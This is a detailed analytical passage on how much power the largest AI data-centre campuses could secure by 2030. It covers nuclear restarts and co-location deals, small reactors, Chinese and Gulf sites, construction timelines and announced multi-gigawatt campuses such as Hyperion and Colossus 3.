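A campus with 2 GW of IT power needs 2.4 to 2.8 GW of facility power, so its peak demand would exceed the combined output of the three reactors by 145 to 545 MW. Each reactor also shuts down for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel. The restart work in three states, from late 2024 to early 2029, will therefore supply less power than Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone is likely to need, and less than half of the 4.9 GW of on-site power that Cleanview counted as operating in October 2026.

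There won't be many more restarts, because owners have dismantled much of the equipment at most of the other American reactors that closed in the past fifteen years.

Upgrades to working reactors, called uprates, could add a comparable amount. The owner fits better turbines, pumps or instruments and runs the reactor at slightly higher power. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal that would add 890 MW, about 40% as much as the three restarts. But that power would be added in small amounts at existing plants, and a campus can use it only through the grid.

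### A contract for nuclear power is not a power line

None of the three shut-down US reactors due to return to service had restarted by the end of November, and none will be wired to a data centre under the present contracts, so the Tom's Hardware headline *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* is misleading. Microsoft and Google have signed power purchase agreements, in which the buyer agrees to pay a set price for a plant's output for 20 or 25 years. The plant feeds the grid, and the buyer's data centres draw power from the grid wherever they are. Microsoft can therefore count Crane's output against the electricity used by its data centres in Virginia or Illinois.

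These contracts add power to the grid, because without them the owners would probably have left Crane and Duane Arnold closed. At PJM's 95% rating for nuclear plants, Crane would count as 793 MW of capacity, or 12% of the region's 6,517 MW shortfall. The net gain is smaller if planners were still counting on the Eddystone units, which give up their capacity status in exchange.

A power purchase agreement doesn't give a campus a substation, a place in the grid connection queue or a transmission line. The Crane contract wouldn't shorten Microsoft's wait for a new gigawatt site in Pennsylvania, though it would leave the region a little less short of power.

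### Campuses beside operating reactors

A company can also build next to an operating nuclear plant. The plant already has power, a large substation and heavy transmission lines, so the company doesn't have to wait for a gas turbine or its air permit. Amazon has arranged to take 1,200 MW at Comanche Peak, a plant southwest of Fort Worth, Texas, whose two reactors produce about 2,400 MW. The owner, Vistra, planned to start deliveries in late 2027 and reach the full amount by 2032.

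The delivery schedule is slow for a plant that is already running. It presumably depends on how fast Amazon can build and how much power Vistra has already sold to others. If deliveries grow evenly, the campus would have 700 to 900 MW by the end of 2030, enough for 500 to 750 MW of IT power. The full 1,200 MW could support 860 MW to 1 GW of IT power, which is less than Colossus 2 has now.

Opponents object that such a campus takes power away from everyone else. The Texas grid has been relying on those 1,200 MW. At PJM's ratings, replacing them would take about 1,460 MW of new gas plants, and an ordinary utility that ordered turbines today would not have them running until after 2031. Until then, other customers would pay higher prices and face a greater risk of shortages.

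The objection is correct about the shortage, but it applies equally to a campus that connects to the grid in the ordinary way, because demand still rises by 1,200 MW and supply stays the same. A campus beside the plant can, however, get its power sooner, while the region is still waiting for replacement supply. It may also avoid paying its share of network costs, even though it may still rely on the network whenever a reactor stops.

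The dispute over payment changed Amazon's other large nuclear project, at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Two utility companies, AEP and Exelon, argued that the original arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in network costs to other customers, and in November 2024 FERC refused to let the plant send more power directly to the campus. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, then signed a new contract under which the power goes through the grid and Amazon pays for transmission. The contract covers up to 1,920 MW and is also due to reach its full amount by 2032. PJM's new rules for co-located campuses are meant to settle who pays network costs at other sites.

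Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, calls existing plants the "bedrock" of supply for data centres (Howland (2026), in *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*). He has an obvious interest, since Constellation owns the largest American fleet of reactors. But the company does seem to take the objection seriously. Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*, reports that it now offers contracts that combine power from existing reactors with new batteries, generation and agreements by other customers to cut demand. A four-hour battery can help on a hot evening, but it cannot replace a reactor's output for a week. How well the contracts answer the critics therefore depends on how much new capacity comes with each deal.

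### Small reactors

Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 MW each, and their designers hope to make most of the parts in factories. AI companies have announced several projects. The dates below are the companies' own, from announcements between August 2025 and January 2026.

| Companies | Place | Planned size | First power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos Power | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 50 MW | 2030 |
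| Meta and Oklo | Pike County, Ohio | 1,200 MW | Part in 2030, all by 2034 |
| Meta and TerraPower | Not yet chosen | 690 MW from two reactors, with an option for six more | 2032 |
| Amazon and X-energy | Near Richland, Washington | 320 MW, later up to 960 MW | 2030s |

Licensing has become quicker. The NRC (2026) approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, after a 14-month review. In November it approved construction of X-energy's first project after an 18-month review. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that the project's four reactors will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical plant in Texas, with spare electricity going to the grid. The company can build the plant under this permit but needs a separate licence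 to load fuel and run it.

Building the first reactor is the harder part. None of the four reactor companies in the table has run a commercial power plant. Their designs also need uranium enriched well beyond the level ordinary reactors use, and few factories in the West can make it. The last large reactors built in the United States, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late even though they used a conventional design and ordinary fuel.

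Kairos's 50 MW project is the most plausible of these before 2031, and even it would have to finish on time. If Oklo also had four of its planned 75 MW reactors running in Ohio by the end of 2030, which would be remarkably fast for a company building its first plants, small reactors would supply AI companies with 350 MW in total, at most a quarter of what Colossus 2 already needs.

### The largest site before and after 2030

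The restarts, the uprates and the Kairos reactor could all deliver power before 2031, but it will go to the grid in several states. They might let a utility accept a large new customer a little earlier, but they would not let a company build a bigger campus than it could with gas. None of the five campuses due to pass 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028 depends on a particular reactor.

A record-sized nuclear campus by 2030 would have to be built beside a large existing plant, and the plant's owner would have to sell nearly all its output to that one customer. Comanche Peak's entire 2,400 MW could support 1,700 to 2,000 MW of IT power, less than the 2,263 MW that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin for 2028. Amazon has contracted for only half of Comanche Peak's output, and full delivery isn't due until 2032. Texas regulators can also impose conditions on a large customer that locates beside an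 existing plant, including requiring it to cut its demand in an emergency.

Nuclear power could matter more in the 2030s. If Meta took all eight of TerraPower's 345 MW reactors and put them on one property, they would produce 2,760 MW, enough for 2.0 to 2.3 GW of IT power. The first two are not due until 2032, and the rest would come later. Oklo's full 1,200 MW, due in 2034, would run a campus smaller than Colossus 2 is today. A reactor campus could set a record in the mid-2030s only if developers built much faster than the nuclear industry has so far, or if the growth of gas-powered sites stalled first.

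## Power for large campuses in China and the Gulf

Most of the delays described so far come from American grid operators, regulators and courts. An international cap would have to cover the largest site in any country, so it matters whether companies elsewhere could build a larger site while American developers wait for power. They are most likely to do so in China, which adds more generating capacity than any other country, or in the Gulf states, which have cheap gas, strong sun and governments eager to host AI.

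### How much capacity each country adds

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China added more than three times France's generating capacity that year (at least 450 GW), while the United States added roughly 50 GW of large power plants. China plans to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, or 300 GW a year, two-thirds of it renewable.

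Accredited capacity is a fairer comparison, since most of the new plants will be renewable. China has its own planning rules, but PJM's ratings give a rough idea. The calculation counts all the non-renewable plants as coal and uses PJM's ratings for solar (13%) and onshore wind (34%) as the low and high cases for renewables:

500 GW × 0.84 = 420 GW

1,000 GW × 0.13 to 0.34 = 130 to 340 GW

China's additions total 550 to 760 GW over five years, or 110 to 150 GW a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put American additions at about 15 GW a year on the same basis, so China adds seven to ten times as much.

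Most of China's new electricity supply will go to factories, vehicles and homes. If Chinese demand grows by 5% a year, close to its recent rate, each year's growth will require another 60 GW of generation running around the clock. But a campus that used 2.5 GW all year would need only 0.2% of China's present generation, or 0.5% of America's, so either country generates enough electricity for one campus. American campuses have to wait for grid connections and equipment, and the International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China, but it also wants faster approval for American power plants, which gives it a reason to stress the national totals.

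### How state planning shortens the wait

In China, the government decides where large data centres should go, whereas American developers choose their own sites and then ask a utility for power. Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* describes the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which has steered large data centres to eight national hubs since 2022. New data centres in these hubs must get more than 80% of their power from green sources. State-owned companies run the grid and can build lines and substations to fit the plan before any customer has signed a contract.

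Local officials also assemble the land. In March 2024 the data centre company VNET announced an agreement with the city of Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and began clearing land the same month. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 data centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). At Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, satellite images show that data centres have replaced whole villages. Residents there have much less chance of stopping a project than the opponents of Project Jupiter in New Mexico.

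Planners can also put data centres in the wrong place. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* reports that many of the inland sites sat idle because customers wanted computing closer to the big cities. A newer cluster at Wuhu is closer to Shanghai, and subsidies there reportedly cover as much as 30% of the cost of AI chips.

Faster approvals have not yet made campuses grow faster. VNET's site took about 20 months from land clearing to reach 221 MW of IT power, and Huawei's at Horinger took 34 months to reach 170 MW. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW of facility power in under 16 months.

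### The largest known sites in China

VNET's Bayin Ulanqab campus is the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) suggests that the chips there may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but calls this speculative. The figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and those for Zhangbei, in Hebei province, come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

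| Site | IT power now (MW) | H100-equivalents now | H100-equivalents per MW | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 | 700 MW and 388,000 in late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 351 MW and 141,000 in early 2028 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 | No expansion listed |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 1,531 MW and about 1.8 million in early 2027 |

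Zhangbei has almost as much power as Horinger but is listed with less than half the computing capacity, because Epoch AI thinks it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this understates the H20, which is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Zhangbei may therefore be more useful for inference than the table suggests.

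Horinger is the most closely studied campus. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026) reported in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that four of its buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of AI hardware. Three were running and the fourth was due to start by December. Epoch AI's directory gives 216 MW for the same four buildings. The directory multiplies each building's capacity by the rack occupancy rate reported for the Horinger area, about 76%, which almost exactly accounts for the difference.

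Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's working buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of an older model. Their 90% range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers this to between 5 and 6%, and even the top of the range is below 10%. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

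### Do chips or power limit Chinese sites?

The main limit on AI campuses in China appears to be chips rather than electricity. About a quarter of the racks around Horinger are empty, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers at home. If electricity were the main limit, server halls would be full and chips would be waiting for power. Empty racks could also mean weak demand, as they did at the earlier inland sites, but that is hard to reconcile with a chip shortage.

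Chinese companies are also renting computing capacity abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access to foreign chips at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, if Washington continues to allow it. Companies with cheap power at home would have little reason to rent abroad if they could buy the chips. Epoch AI forecast in June that DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, four times the capacity of Bayin Ulanqab.

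The supply of chips is small even for one record-sized campus. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they have the computing capacity of about 690,000 H100s, less than half that of Colossus 2. At Horinger's power use of roughly 1.5 kW per chip, they would need about 1.4 GW. A single campus holding all of them would have been the world's largest by power but only about the fifth largest by computing capacity. A cap in megawatts would therefore stop China at a much lower level of computing than the United States.

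The AI company Z.ai claims to have a much larger site than any in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the site's location is secret and that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill one. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full 1 GW site would hold about 665,000 chips, or four-fifths of the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025. The gigawatt is more likely to be the site's planned or electrical capacity, with most of the racks still empty.

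The evidence strongly suggests that chips are the main limit on China's AI campuses now. But better chips alone would not let the campuses China already plans set a record for computing capacity. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, the 700 MW planned at Bayin Ulanqab would provide about 830,000 H100-equivalents, just over half of what Colossus 2 has now. Chinese companies would also need bigger campuses, which they have had little reason to build without the chips to fill them.

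### If China could get more chips

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia by itself before 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing capacity is about 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are slower, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

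A change in American policy could have a much faster effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, considers the effect of the United States selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million would match the computing power of two campuses like today's Colossus 2. They would need about 3 GW of IT power.

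China could probably supply that much power to one place. According to an unconfirmed report, the Horinger campus will grow to as many as 50 buildings, which could support about 3.6 GW if each had as much cooling as each of the present four. Buildings there have taken around two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. A Chinese company could therefore take the record perhaps two years after getting enough chips, or sooner if it had already put up the buildings.

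### Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The Gulf states can get American chips only with the U.S. government's permission. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1 GW data centre called Stargate UAE (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati company G42 is paying for the data centre, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*.

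The planners intend to use nuclear, gas and solar power. Abu Dhabi already has the 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant, and state-owned companies are building a solar and battery project that should deliver a constant 1 GW from 2027. Both supply the general grid. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's present demand. The first gigawatt would take about a twentieth of present demand. At full size, the campus would be a far bigger burden than any single site in China.

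State control also helps in the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the national security adviser and the president's brother, so the customer, the landowner and the power company can settle most disputes within the government. But a new gas plant in Abu Dhabi would normally need turbines from the same three makers that American utilities use, and the government can't make them deliver sooner. China, by contrast, makes most of its own power equipment and exports transformers to the United States.

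Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects that the site will reach 1 GW of IT power and 2.02 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That date now looks too early. The first two buildings, with 200 MW, were finished only in December 2026, when G42 was just mobilising for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those two took about 18 months to build. If the other eight all start in early 2027 and take as long, the full gigawatt will be ready in mid-2028. Staggered construction would push it towards the end of that year. The same developer is more than a year late with a smaller data centre in Ajman, which Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, describes as close to delivery.

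American export licences could delay the site further. G42 or Oracle can reportedly buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for it. Nvidia's current chips equal about 2.5 H100s each, so one year's allowance is just enough to fill the first 200 MW. Supplying the remaining 1.77 million H100-equivalents in two years would require either chips equal to about nine H100s each or a larger allowance. The licences also give the United States a way to enforce a size limit in the Gulf without sending inspectors.

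Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours in March 2026, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says officials will probably spread the campus's other 4 GW across the country and may put parts underground. G42 says only that work is going as planned. If the report is right, the largest single site in the UAE may stop at about 1 GW because of security rather than power supply. Epoch AI would count the dispersed buildings as separate sites, and they would also be separate under most facility caps unless fast links joined them.

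Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. The state-owned AI company Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). At the pace of the first buildings in Abu Dhabi, the first 100 MW would open in early 2028. The finished campus would be roughly as large as Colossus 2.

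### How certain the foreign figures are

Epoch AI has far fewer permits and filings to check its satellite images against for Chinese sites. In June 2026 it estimated that Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but a month later it put the figure at 32,000. Its latest detailed image of Stargate UAE was a year old in November 2026. Public information about the Gulf has also become scarcer since the war. Data Center Map, a directory of data centres, now shows exact locations in parts of the region only to paying clients, according to its page *Stargate UAE*.

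Epoch AI could easily have missed a large Chinese campus, and may have missed Z.ai's. A hidden site with more computing capacity than Colossus 2 is much less likely. It would need about 1.9 million Ascend 910C chips, twice as many as Huawei had sold by March, or around 590,000 smuggled Nvidia chips of the current generation. Either would be possible only if the estimates of chip sales were badly wrong.

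### Could another country take the lead?

Through 2028, a slowdown in the United States would mostly limit the size of the world's largest campus. If every American campus due in late 2027 or early 2028 opened a year late, Google's Goodnight would reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2028, around the time that Abu Dhabi might. QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would then pass both within about three months.

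Abu Dhabi would take a lasting lead in campus size only if American growth nearly stopped. If SpaceXAI finished Colossus 2 at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and nobody in the United States built anything larger, Stargate UAE would have about 12% more computing capacity than Colossus 2 but a third less power. A cap set in megawatts would therefore still count Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest site.

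After 2028, a long American power shortage would do less to limit the growth of the largest AI campuses. Nvidia would keep making chips, and companies that couldn't power them in the United States would look for sites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. How large those sites could get would then depend on American export rules.

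## How large a single site could be by 2030

A campus can't run until its server halls, chips, generators, fuel and permits are all in place. If a company starts several of these jobs at once, the campus opens when the slowest one ends, but the times add up for any jobs that must be done in sequence.

### A sample timeline for 3 GW

Suppose a company starts a campus in January 2027 with 3 GW of IT power, which needs 3.6 to 4.2 GW of facility power. It plans to run the campus on piston engines, and the site needs an interstate gas pipeline. In the first month, the company orders the engines, applies for an air permit, signs a pipeline contract and starts clearing land. The times in the table are typical of recent American projects, except for the year allowed for building the pipeline, which is an assumption.

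| Work | Steps | Total | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server halls | Construction (24 months) | 24 months | January 2029 |
| Power plant | Air permit (18 months) and engine delivery (24 months) at the same time, then installation (10 months) | 34 months | November 2029 |
| Gas pipeline | Federal review (18 months), then construction (12 months) | 30 months | July 2029 |
| Grid connection, if the company also wants one | Study, agreement, substation and upgrades | 30 to 36 months | July 2029 to January 2030 |

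The first computers can start when the halls, the power plant and the pipeline are all ready:

longest of 24, 34 and 30 months = 34 months

That is November 2029. If the company did every step for those three in sequence, it would take 106 months, or almost nine years.

Shortening one job speeds up the project only until another job becomes the slowest. With truck-mounted engines, the company might cut installation from ten months to one and have its power plant ready after 25 months. But the campus would open only four months earlier, because the gas would not arrive until month 30. In Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state needs no federal review, the gas might arrive within 18 months, and the campus could start in February 2029.

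A single missing part, such as a transformer, can delay a whole site. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* says the usual wait for large transformers is one to three years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the transformers that connect a generator to high-voltage lines take three to four years, at least double the old norm of about 18 months. A company that needed these and waited four years would get its first power in January 2031, even if it finished everything else earlier.

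SpaceXAI was far quicker at Colossus 2, where the first 110,000 chips were running about eight months after work began. But it started with an existing building, rented turbines and a state exemption from permits.

A large campus then takes years to fill. SpaceXAI added about 0.9 GW a year at Colossus 2, going from about 240 MW for those first chips in October 2025 to 1,246 MW by late November 2026. Microsoft's schedule for Fairwater Wisconsin has the same pace, from 369 MW in April 2026 to 2,263 MW in May 2028. At that rate, the sample campus would have about 2 GW at the end of 2030 if it started up in February 2029, or about 1.3 GW if it started in November 2029. A campus with more than 3 GW by then will therefore probably be one that a company has already begun.

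### Three cases for the end of 2030

All three cases start from Fairwater Wisconsin, which should be the largest site when it reaches 2,263 MW in May 2028, 2.6 years before the end of 2030.

If nobody builds anything larger, the largest campus at the end of 2030 will still be about 2.3 GW, though Epoch AI's usual error range puts it between 1.6 and 3.2 GW.

If growth instead continues at the rate that companies plan for 2026 to 2028, the record grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, measured from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW. Measured from the newer figure for Colossus 2, the factor is only 1.5. Over 2.6 years, the two rates give:

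2.263 × 1.7^2.6 = 9.0 GW

2.263 × 1.5^2.6 = 6.5 GW

A round figure between them is 8 GW.

If most new power supply arrives two years late, the site that would have set the record at the end of 2028 sets it at the end of 2030. The end of 2028 is 0.6 years after Fairwater's completion date:

2.263 × 1.7^0.6 = 3.1 GW

2.263 × 1.5^0.6 = 2.9 GW

The record would then be about 3 GW, whether or not Fairwater opens on time, as long as the larger sites after it are late.

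The table is based on the usual ratios of facility power to IT power, the 2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin, and Epoch AI's cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Case | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents with 2028 chips | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after 2028 | 2.3 GW | 2.7 to 3.2 GW | 4.5 million | $86 billion |
| Two-year delay | 3 GW | 3.6 to 4.2 GW | 6 million | $114 billion |
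| Steady growth | 8 GW | 9.6 to 11.2 GW | 16 million | $304 billion |

Chips will keep improving, so the computing figures for 2030 are probably too low in every row.

The spread comes mostly from assumptions about how fast the record grows after 2028 and how long campuses are delayed. There is almost no direct evidence about growth after 2028, because Epoch AI lists a site only after construction starts. Each year of delay divides the steady-growth figure by 1.5 to 1.7, so a one-year delay reduces it to 4.3 to 5.3 GW. So far, the largest campuses have been delayed by months more often than by years.

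The pace of construction is a separate check. If Microsoft kept adding 0.9 GW a year in Wisconsin after May 2028, the campus would reach:

2.263 + 2.6 × 0.9 = 4.6 GW

Reaching 8 GW would require adding 2.2 GW a year at one site, about two and a half times the fastest pace so far. Builders have sped up before, so this isn't impossible. xAI added only 0.2 to 0.3 GW a year at the first Colossus in 2024 and 2025. If the fastest pace doubled to 1.8 GW a year, Microsoft could reach almost 7 GW. But it would have to secure enough power plants, transformers and electricians for a single site, and it has not announced such an expansion.

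The largest site at the end of 2030 will most likely have between 3 and 5 GW of IT power. This range is closer to the result of a two-year delay than to that of steady growth. The record would stay at 2.3 GW only if every larger project failed or ran late, and several companies have already bought land, signed leases or obtained permits for bigger sites.

### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters have expected campuses of several gigawatts for some time. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* cited plans for campuses of 1 to 5 GW. By then, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was studying how the United States could build 5 GW clusters by about 2030.

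Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers went further and projected about 9 GW in 2030. It started from the first Colossus, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and extended its finding that the leading machine's power needs had doubled every year. On that trend the largest machine would need about 1 GW now, and Colossus 2 already has more. Growth is ahead of the forecast so far, but the plans for 2028 imply slower growth than a doubling every year.

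The record for IT power at a single site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 39 GW at the end of 2030. All the AI data centres in the world had about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Growth has to slow well before the end of 2030, so extrapolating the trend proves little about how large a site could be by then.

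| Forecast | Largest site | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that Epoch AI cited in 2024 | 1 to 5 GW | By 2030 |
| Institute for Progress | 5 GW | About 2030 |
| Epoch AI's 2025 extrapolation | 9 GW | 2030 |
| Trend since mid-2024, extended | 39 GW | End of 2030 |
| Largest site now under construction | 2.3 GW | May 2028 |

### Announced campuses of 5 GW or more

Any 5 GW site in 2030 would almost certainly be one that developers have already announced. They have announced many sites that large, especially in Texas, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider only a few of them real. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest proposals in the first half of the year still planned to run entirely off-grid.

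A credible project needs a tenant, generating equipment with a delivery date, enough gas and the permits to burn it. Project Matador in Texas, for example, still lacked a tenant in June. The table covers better-placed projects and two others that drew attention in 2026. Paducah is slightly below 5 GW.

| Campus | Planned power | Tenant | Power plants and gas | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketon, Ohio | About 10 GW | OpenAI, for 20 years | First plant of 1.7 GW, later 9 to 10 GW | First plant before state regulators |
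| GW Ranch, Texas | 7.65 GW | Amazon | 35 large turbines, near the gas fields | Air permit issued |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | About 7.5 GW of gas plants | Meta | Branch pipeline under construction | Three of ten plants approved |
| Colossus 3, Arizona | 6 GW | SpaceX itself | Nearby plant to grow from 1 GW to over 6 GW | County vote due on 9 December |
| Ridgeline, West Virginia | 5 GW | None known | Gas and solar | Challenge over land cleared, other gaps remain |
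| Paducah, Kentucky | 4.6 GW | Unclear | New plants dedicated to the campus | Unclear |

Piketon has the strongest tenant and the most official support. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is financing the campus next to a former uranium enrichment plant as part of a trade deal between the United States and Japan. In August 2026, OpenAI leased the site from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) adds that Nvidia will provide the computing equipment.

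Ohio has also helped with the power lines by asking PJM to use a planning method that PJM had created for New Jersey's offshore wind farms, and PJM has signed an agreement to study $4.2 billion of lines for the campus (Marcellus Drilling News, *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue*, 2026). The plan includes 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage on the American grid, and about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, 2026).

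But Piketon will probably be far from finished in 2030. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, describes a six-year construction project, which would end in about 2032. The first plant, at 1.7 GW, could support 1.2 to 1.4 GW of IT power, but Ohio's regulators were still considering it in November. SoftBank would need 6 to 7 GW of generation running by the end of 2030 to supply 5 GW of IT power. Buying all 10.2 GW could take a third to a half of GE Vernova's planned output for a year, depending on how much of the power comes from steam turbines. Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*, reports that analysts see more risk than promise in the power plant.

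Hyperion is further along because Meta can build on a campus that already has a pipeline contract and three approved plants. Together with the seven that Entergy and Meta announced in March 2026, the plants would have about 7.5 GW of capacity. At PJM's 78% rating for gas and a facility ratio of 1.2, they could support:

7.46 × 0.78 ÷ 1.2 = 4.8 GW of IT power

If only half the new capacity were ready by the end of 2030, the figure would be about 3.2 GW. If the new plants take about four years, like the first ones, they will enter service in 2030 or soon after. The branch pipeline could carry enough gas for about 6.4 GW of efficient plants. Meta could therefore plausibly build a 3 or 4 GW campus if Entergy gets its turbines and Louisiana approves the plants.

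Unlike most of the other sites, GW Ranch has a permit for its whole power plant. The plant's 7.65 GW could support 5.5 to 6.4 GW of IT power if no turbines are held in reserve. The obstacle is the long wait for large turbines. GW Ranch could surpass Hyperion in size if Amazon already holds early production slots, but most of the plant will open after 2031 if Amazon has to order at the back of the queue.

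SpaceX announced its Arizona campus in November 2026, and Elon Musk has since named it Colossus 3. The site plan has up to nine data centre buildings in four stages, according to ServerNews' *6 ГВт для ИИ в аризонских пустынях* (2026). The power would come through two rural electricity cooperatives, and SpaceX says the nearby Apache power station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW (Occhino, *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers*, 2026). The company has promised to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades.

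SpaceX's announced budget of about $50 billion looks too small for the full 6 GW campus. With that much facility power, the site would have 4.3 to 5 GW of IT power and cost $163 to $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The buildings, land and utility works alone would cost $51 to $60 billion, so the budget may exclude most of the chips or cover only the first stages.

Approvals are also at an early stage. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has asked the county to delay its vote, and the state's utility regulator has to approve the electricity contracts. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) cites a local radio station's report that gas turbines would power the campus until the cooperative can supply it. SpaceX does not appear to have confirmed this.

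If SpaceX used turbines as bridge power for its Arizona campus, it would need a major permit, which takes longer to get, well before the campus reached full size. In November, Texas let the company run 35 turbines totaling 750 MW at its other new campus, Starbase, which could support about 540 to 630 MW of IT power. The permit allows up to 248 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, two tons below the usual limit for a minor permit in a clean area. At the same emission rate, 6 GW of turbines would release almost 2,000 tons a year.

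Ridgeline and Paducah are weaker candidates. Ridgeline still has gaps in permitting and grid planning, according to Patel (2026), in *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia*, although the state's regulators have rejected a claim that its developer, Fundamental Data, lacked the right to use the site. At Paducah, a group led by the investment firm Brookfield and the power company NextEra plans to build a $100 billion campus on federal land (Patel (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*). At $38 billion per gigawatt for the campus and about $5 billion per gigawatt for its power plant, that would buy 2.3 GW of IT power, no more than Microsoft plans in Wisconsin.

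At least two campuses, Hyperion and GW Ranch, could pass 3 GW by the end of 2030, and Piketon and Colossus 3 could too if their builders were unusually fast. None of the four has both the permits and a confirmed supply of turbines for 8 GW of computers.

### Is power the binding limit?

People who study AI's power supply disagree about how much it restricts growth. In a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI computers, so AI companies can outbid utilities for equipment. Developers who generate their own power typically ask for start dates in 2027 and 2028, while dates for grid connections often slip towards 2030.

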